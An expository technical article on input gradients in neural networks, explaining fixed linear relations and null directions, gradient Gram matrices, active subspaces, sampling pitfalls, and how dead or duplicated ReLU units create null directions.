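# Linear dependencies and null directions in neural network input gradients

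## Input gradients and a first example of a fixed linear relation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes one or more numbers as output. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of one output with respect to the entries of the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that entry changes. The gradient normally differs from one input to the next, but in some networks its entries satisfy the same linear equation at every input. For example, the first entry minus the second plus the third might always equal zero. Such an equation is called a fixed linear relation. Moving the input in the direction given by the equation's coefficients never changes the output, so that direction is called a null direction of the network.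 Researchers use input gradients to explain what networks compute, so it matters which patterns in a gradient depend on the particular input and which would appear at any input.

### Layers, ReLU units and logits

Most networks consist of layers of units. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the standard layer as two steps. Unit j first computes its pre-activation, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, which is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs xᵢ plus a constant bⱼ, called the bias. A nonlinear function φ then turns the pre-activation into the unit's activation, φ(zⱼ), which goes on to the next layer. Each unit's weights form one row of the layer's weight matrix, with one entry per input.

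A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit is active at inputs where its pre-activation is positive. The slope of ReLU is 1 where the pre-activation is positive, 0 where it is negative, and undefined where it is exactly zero. Without a nonlinear φ, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum with the same gradient everywhere.

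A classification network outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. A language model outputs a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … into probabilities pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Every logit appears in the denominator, so the probability of one class can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using the logit to generate images typical of a class. Differentiating a logit therefore gives a different result from differentiating a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call the gradient of a single logit the logit gradient and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss the loss gradient. The cross-entropy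 loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to a chosen class, usually the correct one.

### The gradient, the chain rule and the Jacobian

The input gradient of a network output F is the vector g = (∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂xₙ). When the input changes by a small vector d, F changes by approximately the dot product g · d = g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ. This first-order approximation treats the network as a linear function near the current input. If g · d is zero, the two vectors are orthogonal, and a small step along d does not change F to first order.

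The chain rule gives the gradient of a deep network. The derivative of a composition is the product of the derivatives of its parts, so a single unit's activation changes with xᵢ at the rate wⱼᵢφ′(zⱼ). Across several layers, as Ancona and colleagues explain, the derivative is a sum over every path from the input entry to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. In a ReLU network every slope is 0 or 1, so a path through an inactive unit contributes nothing. Backpropagation computes this sum layer by layer, starting from the output, and gives all the partial derivatives in one pass, however many entries the input has.

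A network with several outputs has one input gradient per output. These gradients are the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, so a classifier with 1,000 logits has a Jacobian with 1,000 rows at every input. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use the chain rule to write the Jacobian of a stack of layers as the product of the individual layers' Jacobians.

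These definitions also apply when the input is a vector of hidden activations rather than pixels or other raw data. The layers after any hidden layer, meaning any layer before the last, form a function whose input is that hidden layer's activations, so any result about input gradients has a counterpart at each hidden layer. Interpretability research on language models mostly works with gradients of this kind. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, maps the final version of that vector to the logits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer as the input and the residual stream at the final layer as the output, and averages the Jacobian between them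 over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is one square matrix per layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer shifts what the model will later produce.

### What interpreters do with gradients

A saliency map displays the size of the gradient as an image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most. The maps take little compute, but they are rough. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as visually noisy and, at best, loosely matched to the regions a person would pick out. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method, with a warning about noise.

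Gradient times input multiplies each signed partial derivative by the corresponding input value. Ancona and colleagues illustrate how this differs from the gradient alone with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra unit of money earns far more in the second investment. But if the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives their contributions to the final capital, which are 1,050 and 100. These products also depend on where zero lies on the input scale. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, shifted the pixel values of a set of handwritten digits from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks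 had the same outputs and gradients on corresponding images, but gradient times input produced different maps.

Both methods evaluate the gradient at one point, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-unit example: F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function goes flat at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and a saliency map would show x as irrelevant. Their remedy, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline input x′ such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiplies by the difference:

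(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions of all the input entries always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The most common use of gradients inside language models is to estimate, to first order, the effect of replacing an activation. Activation patching measures this effect by running the model on one prompt, overwriting a single component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and recording the change in some output score M. Each component requires a separate run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024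 tokens. Attribution patching instead estimates the change in M with the dot product ∇M · δ, where ∇M is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation and δ is the change the patch would make to the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

Because the estimate is linear, it ignores the curvature of M. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the leading error as ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and traces most of it to nonlinearities in the later layers rather than at the patched component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also attributes the large residuals to curvature. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only as a filter, and rerun the model on the components that score highest.

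All of these methods start from the same vector of partial derivatives. If the entries of that vector satisfy the same equation at every input, the equation limits what any of the methods can return. Even a very small network can produce such an equation.

### Three inputs, two units

Take a network with three inputs and two ReLU units. The first unit has the weight row (1, 1, 0), the second has (0, 1, 1), both biases are zero, and the output is the sum of the two activations:

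F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃).

By the chain rule, an active unit contributes its weight row to the gradient and an inactive one contributes nothing. That leaves four cases.

| Active units | Gradient (g₁, g₂, g₃) | g₁ − g₂ + g₃ |
|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 2, 1) | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| first only | (1, 1, 0) | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| second only | (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

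The gradient takes four different values, all of which satisfy g₁ − g₂ + g₃ = 0. This holds because the vector v = (1, −1, 1) is orthogonal to both weight rows. Its dot product with (1, 1, 0) is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and with (0, 1, 1) it is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. Every gradient of this network is the sum of the rows whose units are active, so v is orthogonal to every gradient regardless of which units are active.

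Moving the input along v does not change the output. At x = (1, 2, 3) the pre-activations are 3 and 5, and F = 8. Adding 2v gives (3, 0, 5) and adding 100v gives (101, −98, 103), and both inputs have the same pre-activations and output as x. A step of the same length as 2v in the direction (1, 1, 1) leads to (3, 4, 5) and doubles the output to 16. Because the pre-activations do not change along v, the output is constant at any distance, not only to first order. This holds even at inputs where x₁ + x₂ or x₂ + x₃ is zero and the gradient does not exist.

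The vector v is orthogonal to the gradient at every input, which is a much stronger property than being orthogonal to it at one input. Any single gradient in three dimensions is orthogonal to at least a plane of vectors, so finding one such vector does not show that there is a fixed linear relation. At (1, 2, −5), for example, only the first unit is active and the gradient is (1, 1, 0), so a small change in x₃ has no effect. F stays at 3 as x₃ rises from −5 to −3, but at x₃ = 0 the second unit is active and F is 5. The direction (0, 0, 1) was flat at (1, 2, −5) only because the second unit was off, much as the function of Sundararajan and colleagues was flat at x = 2.

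The relation also holds when the rest of the network changes. If the two activations feed into further layers instead of being added, the chain rule still gives a gradient of the form c₁(1, 1, 0) + c₂(0, 1, 1), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the input. Since v is orthogonal to both rows, g₁ − g₂ + g₃ = 0 for any c₁ and c₂. If the enlarged network has many outputs, every row of its Jacobian satisfies the same equation. Adding a third unit to the first layer can break the relation. If its weight row is (1, 0, 0) and all three units are active, the gradient of the sum of their activations is (2, 2, 1), so g₁ − g₂ + g₃ = 1. The relation would still hold if the third unit were dead, meaning that it is never active on the inputs considered.

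The relation in the example arose because two weight rows cannot span three dimensions. In any first layer with fewer units than inputs, some input direction is orthogonal to every weight row. Large trained networks may have other sources of fixed linear relations. Bushnaq and colleagues list linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer as one of the ways in which different weights can implement the same function. It remains to explain where these relations come from in the architectures people use, and how to find them in networks with billions of weights, which are too large to check by inspection. Bushnaq and colleagues look for zero eigenvalues in an average of products of Jacobians over the data, but they do not expect exact zeros in real models, so this method needs a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero.

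In the two-unit network, g₂ equals g₁ + g₃ at every input, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is never smaller than the other two. This relation follows from six weights in the network. Someone who looked at a thousand of its saliency maps would find x₂ at or tied for the top in all of them, and might think they had discovered something about the data. How much an interpreter can conclude from such a pattern about the model or the task it learned depends on where the relation came from.

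## What a null direction is, and what it is not

The two-unit network has the same null direction at every input. Claims about trained networks are usually narrower, because researchers check only certain kinds of input, so an exact definition has to name a domain. Let D be an open set of inputs, meaning that every point in it can move a little in any direction without leaving the set, and let F be a scalar output. A non-zero vector v is a null direction of F on D if v · g(x) = 0 at every x in D where the gradient g(x) exists. For example, (0, 1) is a null direction of F(x) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) on the half-plane where x₂ is negative, because the ReLU term is zero there, but it is not a null direction on the whole plane.

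### Why the average gradient is not enough

Every null direction is orthogonal to the average gradient under any probability distribution on D, because it is orthogonal to the gradient at every point in D. Other directions can also be orthogonal to the average, so this test is not enough to identify null directions. For example, if F(x) = x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the gradient 2x averages to zero because its values at x and −x cancel. Yet the output depends on x, since F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1.

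Statisticians know this problem from models of the form F(x) = f(u · x), where the aim is to recover the unknown direction u. The average gradient is E[f′(u · x)]u, where E denotes the average over inputs. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* that this average gradient reveals u only if the average slope E[f′(u · x)] is not zero.

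When gradients are averaged over inputs, positive and negative values can cancel, and this can hide several directions at once. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) uses the test function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, which ignores all other inputs. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ + x₅, which averages to zero when the inputs are independent and normally distributed around zero. The same is true of the other four derivatives, so the average gradient is zero for the five variables that matter as well as for those that do not. The averaged Jacobians in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are subject to the same cancellation, so a direction that one of them maps to zero may still matter on individual prompts.

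Squaring before averaging prevents this. In the x² example, the average squared gradient is 4E[x²], which is 4/3 when x is uniform between −1 and 1.

### The gradient Gram matrix

The gradient Gram matrix holds these squared averages for all directions together. It is the n × n matrix

C = E[g gᵀ],

where n is the number of input entries, and its entry in row i and column j is the average of gᵢgⱼ. For any fixed vector v,

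vᵀCv = E[vᵀg gᵀv] = E[(v · g)²].

The first equality holds because v does not depend on the input, so it can move inside the average. The second holds because vᵀg and gᵀv are the same number. The right-hand side is an average of squares, which are never negative, so vᵀCv = 0 exactly when v · g(x) = 0 for all x outside a set of probability zero.

When this happens, Cv = E[g (g · v)] is also zero, so v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero. Conversely, Cv = 0 implies vᵀCv = 0. The vectors satisfying vᵀCv = 0 therefore form a subspace, the null space of C, so any non-zero linear combination of null directions is also a null direction.

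For the two-unit network, let the three inputs be independent standard normal variables. Both units are then active with probability 1/3, each is active alone with probability 1/6, and neither is active with probability 1/3. Averaging the outer products of the four gradients gives

| C | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 5/6 | 5/3 | 5/6 |
| x₃ | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The eigenvalues are 5/2 for (1, 2, 1), 1/6 for (1, 0, −1) and 0 for (1, −1, 1). No entry of the matrix is zero, so looking for inputs with small derivatives would not reveal the null direction. The same is true of Beaglehole and colleagues' ring when it is shortened from five variables to four. The sum then factors into (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄). Each variable affects the sum, but (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are null directions.

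The matrix C predates its use in machine learning. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, trace it to the statistician Samarov, who studied it as one of several "average derivative functionals", and they take the term "active subspace" from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis on simulations of chemical kinetics. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, prove that each eigenvalue of C equals the mean squared derivative of the function along its eigenvector. Engineers use this to reduce the number of inputs they must vary in a computationally intensive simulation. They keep the active subspace, spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and drop the remaining directions, of which null directions are the extreme case. Constantine and colleagues give the example of exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which depends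 on both inputs but is constant along (0.3, −0.7).

Statisticians call C the expected gradient outer product (EGOP). The machine-learning literature more often uses the average gradient outer product (AGOP). In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) distinguish the AGOP, which averages a trained model's gradients over a particular dataset, from the EGOP, which averages the target function's gradients over the full distribution of inputs.

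### From zero slope to constant output

The Gram matrix contains only first derivatives, but a zero eigenvalue also has consequences for steps of any length. Suppose F is continuously differentiable and the input distribution has positive density everywhere on D. If v · g(x) were non-zero at some point, then by continuity it would be non-zero in a small ball around that point. The ball would have positive probability, so vᵀCv would be positive. Therefore, if vᵀCv = 0, then v · g(x) = 0 at every point of D.

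Suppose the whole segment from x to x + tv lies in D, and let h(s) = F(x + sv). By the chain rule, h′(s) = v · g(x + sv) = 0 for every s between 0 and t. So h is constant on that interval, and F(x + tv) = F(x).

ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. Kinks have probability zero under any density, so they do not affect C, and Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) remark in a footnote to *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that they cause no practical difficulty. The proof does need an extra step, because a whole segment can lie inside a kink, as the line x₂ = 0 does for F(x) = ReLU(x₂). Almost every line parallel to v meets the exceptional inputs only in a set of length zero. A ReLU network's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, so its change along such a line is the integral of its slope, which is zero. Any remaining segment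 is a limit of segments on which F is constant, so by continuity F is constant there too.

The result fails without continuity. A hard-threshold unit returns 0 for negative pre-activations and 1 for positive ones. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so C is the zero matrix and every direction passes the test, even though the output jumps from 0 to 1. Constantine and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming absolute continuity, the property that makes a change in the output equal to the integral of its slope.

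When D is the whole input space, a function with null directions can be written using fewer variables. Tansley and colleagues list three equivalent descriptions of such a function. It is constant along some subspace, its gradient always lies in the orthogonal complement of that subspace, and it has the form F(x) = f(Ax) for a matrix A with fewer rows than there are inputs. In the two-unit network, the rows of A are the two weight rows.

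For a network with K outputs, the Jacobian J replaces the gradient, and C = E[JᵀJ] is the sum of the Gram matrices of the individual outputs. Since vᵀCv = E[‖Jv‖²], it is zero only when v is orthogonal to the gradients of all K outputs. For example, with the two outputs x₁ and x₂, (0, 1) is a null direction of the first output but not of the pair. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) weights the outputs with a matrix R, which gives E[JᵀRJ]. If R is positive definite, (Jv)ᵀR(Jv) is zero only when Jv is zero, so the choice of R does not affect exact null directions. It can change the ranking of near-null directions, along which the average squared component of the gradient is small but not zero.

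### A horseshoe-shaped domain

The proof applies to segments that stay inside D. A line parallel to v can leave D and re-enter it, and the output may then differ between the two parts of the line inside D.

Let D be a horseshoe in the plane. Its base runs from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 3 at heights x₂ between 0 and 1. Two arms, each one unit wide, rise from the ends of the base to height 3, with a gap between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2. Let F be zero on the base and the left arm, and let F(x) = (x₂ − 1)² on the part of the right arm above height 1. F and its gradient are both zero where the right arm meets the base, so F is continuously differentiable on D.

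Small changes in x₁ never change F, so the gradient is orthogonal to v = (1, 0) at every point of the horseshoe. Under a uniform distribution, C has 32/21 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, so v has eigenvalue zero. But the points (0.5, 2) and (2.5, 2) lie on the same line parallel to v, and F is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The horseshoe is connected, so connectedness alone does not prevent F from differing between two points on such a line.

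Constantine and colleagues state that if the trailing eigenvalues are zero, the function takes equal values at any two points of the domain that differ only along the corresponding eigenvectors. They place no condition on the shape of the domain, and the horseshoe is a counterexample. The statement is correct on convex domains, which contain the segment between any two of their points. Their own examples, which use a square and a set of Gaussian variables, have convex domains. Later engineering papers, from *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) to *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026), state the result in the same general form.

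Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues (2021) give the missing condition in *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information*. For null directions, it requires that any two points of D that differ only along null directions can be joined by a smooth path that stays inside D and moves only along null directions. They show that the condition is needed, because without it a function could take a different constant value on each disconnected piece, as F does at height 2. The path has to be the straight segment if there is only one null direction, but it can bend around a gap if there are two or more.

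This matters for networks when D is the region around the training data instead of the whole input space. For example, F(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 2) has zero gradient at every data point if the data lie only where x₁ is below 1 or above 2. The Gram matrix is then zero, so every direction counts as null. Yet the output is 0 for the data below 1 and 1 for the data above 2, because it changes only in the gap. A classifier that is flat around each of two well-separated classes could likewise have negligible gradients on all its training images and still tell the classes apart.

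### Other relations among gradients

Gradients satisfy other linear relations that are easy to confuse with a null direction. Some hold at only one input. For example, the two-unit network is flat along (0, 0, 1) at the input (1, 2, −5).

In other cases an equation holds at every input, but its coefficients vary with the input. Let F(x) = x₁/x₂ for positive x₁ and x₂. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number c leaves the ratio unchanged, so F(cx) = F(x). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ = 0, where the coefficients are the input's own entries. The flat direction is therefore (1, 1) at the point (1, 1) and (2, 1) at the point (2, 1). The gradients at these points are (1, −1) and (1, −2), and no nonzero vector is orthogonal to both. Layer normalisation also produces a relation of this kind, because it rescales its input. For the squared length F(x) = x₁²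 + x₂², the flat direction at each point is tangent to the circle through that point centred at the origin. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) uses squared length as an example of a function with no active subspace, since all the eigenvalues of C are equal under a uniform density.

The gradients of different outputs at one input can also be linearly dependent. A network with outputs x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ has the Jacobian rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x₂, x₁), and the third row is always x₂ times the first plus x₁ times the second. The first two rows span the plane, so no input direction is null. The gradients are always dependent when a network has more outputs than inputs.

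Gradients of one output at different inputs can be linearly dependent. For F(x) = x₁² + x₂², the gradients at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the third is the sum of the first two. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so this would happen for any differentiable function of two variables. If the gradients form the rows of a matrix G, a null direction on the sampled inputs is a nonzero vector v with Gv = 0, which is a relation among the columns. A dependence between samples is a relation among the rows, aᵀG = 0 for some nonzero vector a.

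A function can have a null direction in its weights without having one in its input. For example, F(x) = w₁w₂x, with one input and two non-zero weights, has the weight gradient (w₂x, w₁x), which is orthogonal to (w₁, −w₂) at every x. This is because multiplying one weight by any non-zero constant and dividing the other by it leaves the function unchanged. The derivative with respect to the input is w₁w₂, which is not zero, so the input has no null direction. A function can also have a null direction in its input but not in its weights. With weights (1, 0), F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the null direction (0, 1) in its input, but its weight gradient is (x₁, x₂), whose entries satisfy no fixed relation.

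Bushnaq and colleagues work with weight gradients. They compare a network with altered weights to the original using the mean squared difference between their outputs on the training data. At the original weights, the matrix of second derivatives of this measure is, up to a constant factor, a Gram matrix of weight gradients. Its zero eigenvalues correspond to weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged to first order. Null directions of a hidden layer produce such eigenvalues. If a layer computes pre-activations z = Wa from activations a, and u is a null direction of the rest of the network with respect to z, then adding the matrix ucᵀ to W, for any vector c, moves z along the null direction by (c · a)u. Each null direction in z therefore gives as many of these weight directions as a has entries.

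### The sampling trap

Researchers cannot compute C exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by averaging over a finite sample of inputs. N sampled inputs and K outputs give at most NK gradient rows, so the estimated matrix has rank at most NK. If NK is smaller than the input dimension n, at least n − NK independent directions have an estimated eigenvalue of zero, whatever function the network computes.

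The function F(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² has no null direction. But if we sample its gradient only at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), we get (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so (0, 0, 1) appears to be a null direction. Its estimated eigenvalue is exactly zero, so neither a stricter threshold nor higher numerical precision would reveal the mistake. In an image model, a colour input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so the gradients of one logit on 1,000 images leave at least 149,528 directions with an estimated eigenvalue of zero.

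Constantine and colleagues note that if nothing is known about C beforehand, approximating it at full rank takes at least n gradients, and even n may not be enough. Prior knowledge can sharply reduce this number. If F is known to have the form h(a · x), then one non-zero gradient gives the direction of a, and every direction orthogonal to it is null. Without that knowledge, the same gradient still gives n − 1 candidate directions, but no reason to believe that any of them is null.

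Constantine and Gleich prove a bound on the sample size needed to estimate an eigenvalue λₖ to a given relative error. The sample size it requires grows only with the logarithm of n, but it also grows with the square of λ₁/λₖ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue a hundredth the size of the largest requires 10,000 times the sample that the largest does, and the requirement grows without limit as λₖ approaches zero. The bound is therefore useful to engineers, who want the strongest directions, but not for telling a zero eigenvalue from a tiny one.

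A finite sample can suggest false null directions, but it can't miss a true one, because a true null direction is orthogonal to every gradient and so has an estimated eigenvalue of zero in every sample from D. Adding inputs can therefore only remove false candidates. If the number of zero eigenvalues falls as one adds inputs, some of the candidates were false. A stable count is better evidence but can still mislead, because some units are rarely active. A unit that is active on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being inactive on all of 1,000 random inputs.

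Rounding can also make a small eigenvalue indistinguishable from zero, though this is a smaller problem. Constantine and Gleich describe an equivalent calculation that uses the singular values of the stacked gradients. The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix, so a singular value 10⁻⁸ times the largest corresponds to an eigenvalue 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest, which is about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Working with the singular values keeps a direction with such a small eigenvalue distinguishable from an exact null direction.

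Testing a candidate v on fresh inputs, which were not used to choose it, avoids the sampling trap. With v fixed, one computes v · g(x) at each new input and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the three-variable example, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 2, 2), and its dot product with (0, 0, 1) is 2, so one fresh input is enough to reject the candidate. If M fresh inputs all give zero up to rounding, then with 95% confidence the relation fails on at most about 3/M of the distribution. Ruling out failures on more than one input in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 fresh inputs.

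A second check compares F(x + tv) with F(x) for large steps that end inside D. It would have shown the difference between the two arms of the horseshoe, which gradients could not show no matter how many were computed. Neither check proves that a relation holds at every input, and the proof for the two-unit network used the weights instead.

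## Hidden layers as a source: too few units, dead units and duplicated units

Sampled gradients can support a fixed linear relation, but proving one takes the weights. In a ReLU network the proof starts at the first layer. Write W₁ for that layer's weight matrix, with one row wⱼ per unit. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is active at x and a 0 for each inactive unit. Let b(x) be the signal that backpropagation returns to the layer, meaning the partial derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's activations. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

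g(x) = W₁ᵀ D(x) b(x) = Σⱼ Dⱼⱼ(x) bⱼ(x) wⱼ.

The input x affects only the coefficients in this sum, and D(x) sets the coefficients of inactive units to zero. So throughout a domain, the gradient stays in the span of the weight rows of the units that are active somewhere in that domain. Any non-zero vector orthogonal to all those rows is a null direction, whatever the later layers compute. If the rows span r dimensions and the input has n entries, there are at least n − r independent null directions.

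### Counting null directions

Suppose a network reads 28 by 28 pixel images, so n = 784, and its weights are generic. This means that any 784 rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent, or all of the rows if there are fewer than 784. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability one.

With 100 units in the first layer, the rows span at most 100 dimensions, which leaves at least 684 null directions even if every unit is active. Each dead unit adds one more. With 1,000 units, there are 216 more rows than the 784 input dimensions, so dead units create null directions only when more than 216 units are dead. With 300 dead units, there are 84 null directions.

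These counts are lower bounds, because later layers may add more null directions. With a single hidden layer, the bound is often exact. Let the output be Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(zⱼ), where zⱼ is unit j's pre-activation and aⱼ its outgoing weight. When the input crosses the boundary zⱼ = 0 at a point where no other unit switches, the gradient jumps by aⱼwⱼ. A null direction is orthogonal to the gradients on both sides, so it is orthogonal to their difference. If every live unit has a non-zero outgoing weight and switches somewhere in the domain where no other unit does, the null directions are exactly the vectors orthogonal to the live rows.

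### Dead on the data and dead everywhere

Add a third unit to the two-unit network, with weights (1, 0, 0) and bias −10:

F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − 10).

When all three inputs lie between 0 and 1, the new unit's pre-activation lies between −10 and −9, so the unit is dead on this box and g₁ − g₂ + g₃ = 0 holds there as before. The relation fails once x₁ exceeds 10, because the third unit then adds its own row to the gradient. The three weight rows are linearly independent, so checking the rank of W₁ would not have revealed the relation on the box.

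On an unbounded input space, a first-layer unit can be dead only if its weight row is all zeros, because otherwise a long enough step along wⱼ makes its pre-activation positive. Real inputs are usually bounded. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, a unit's highest possible pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, which is −9 for the unit above. When this maximum is negative, the unit is dead on every possible image, which can be checked from its weights and bias alone. When the maximum is positive, the unit may still be inactive on every training image, because the images that would activate it look nothing like digits. The null direction then holds on the data but may fail on noise or adversarial images. Deeper ReLU layers receive only non-negative activations, so a unit there with no positive weights and a negative bias is dead on every input.

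Unbounded inputs require a probabilistic definition of a dead unit. In *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) count a unit as dead if its probability of being active is below some small ε. For independent standard normal inputs, this probability is Φ(bias/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the length of the unit's weight row. With ε = 0.001, a unit is dead if its bias is below about −3.1‖w‖. For the third unit, bias/‖w‖ is −10 and the probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Under that distribution, v = (1, −1, 1) is strictly a near-null direction, with vᵀCv also about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, but no one could distinguish it from an exact null direction using a sample of feasible size.

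### Before and after the nonlinearity

Dead units complicate gradients taken at the hidden layer, because "the hidden layer" can mean its pre-activations or its activations. The third unit behaves as follows on the box.

| Quantity | Values on the box | Derivative of F with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation z₃ | from −10 to −9 | 0 |
| Activation ReLU(z₃) | always 0 | 1 |

The pre-activation z₃ varies, but this does not affect the output because the slope of ReLU is zero there, so the z₃ axis is a null direction of the function that maps pre-activations to the output. The activation is constant, so its axis is a direction in which the data does not vary. The gradient along that axis need not be zero, since overwriting the activation with another value would change the output.

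The derivative of 1 in the last row of the table is the unit's outgoing weight. Changing that weight to −50 would change the derivative to −50 without changing any output on the box. Training on the box does not correct the weight, because the derivative of the loss with respect to an outgoing weight is the activation times the backpropagated signal, and the activation is zero. The weight keeps the value it had when the unit died, unless weight decay shrinks it.

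*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. In the full set of weights that reach the lowest possible training error, the readout weights contain an arbitrary part that acts only on hidden directions no training input occupies. This part is zero in the solutions with the smallest total squared weights. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly point out that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, pushes unused weights towards zero. After long training with weight decay, the derivative at a dead unit's activation may therefore be small as well. The weight penalty would be the cause, since the outputs on the data don't constrain this derivative.

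### Duplicated units, low-rank weights and always-active units

A layer with many live units can still produce null directions if its weight rows are linearly dependent. Two units whose rows are multiples of each other add only one dimension to the span, even if their biases differ and they switch at different inputs. If 217 of the 1,000 units in the digit network are copies of others, only 783 distinct rows remain, which leaves one null direction even if no unit is dead.

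When two units have the same incoming weights and bias, their activations are equal at every input. The data therefore doesn't vary along the difference between the two activations, just as it doesn't vary along the activation of a dead unit. Adding 5 to the first unit's outgoing weight and subtracting 5 from the second's leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient along the difference by 10.

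Some weight matrices have dependent rows by design. To cut the number of weights from 784,000 to 89,200, an engineer can replace the 1,000 × 784 matrix W₁ with a product AB, where A is 1,000 × 50 and B is 50 × 784. Every row of W₁ is then a combination of the 50 rows of B, so at least 734 independent pixel directions are null.

Units that are always active on the data can also create null directions, though less obviously. A ReLU unit that never switches off is linear on that data. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 units are always active and the other 700 switch. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the 300 always-active units together add the same vector, Σ aⱼwⱼ, to every gradient. The gradients therefore span at most 701 dimensions, 700 for the switching units and one for this fixed vector. That leaves at least 83 null directions on the data, even though no unit is dead and W₁ has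 full rank. If the network has ten logits, each has its own fixed vector, so at least 74 directions are null for all ten. If the hidden layer instead feeds a second layer of 50 units, the always-active units contribute at most 50 dimensions, one for each second-layer unit, and at least 34 null directions remain.

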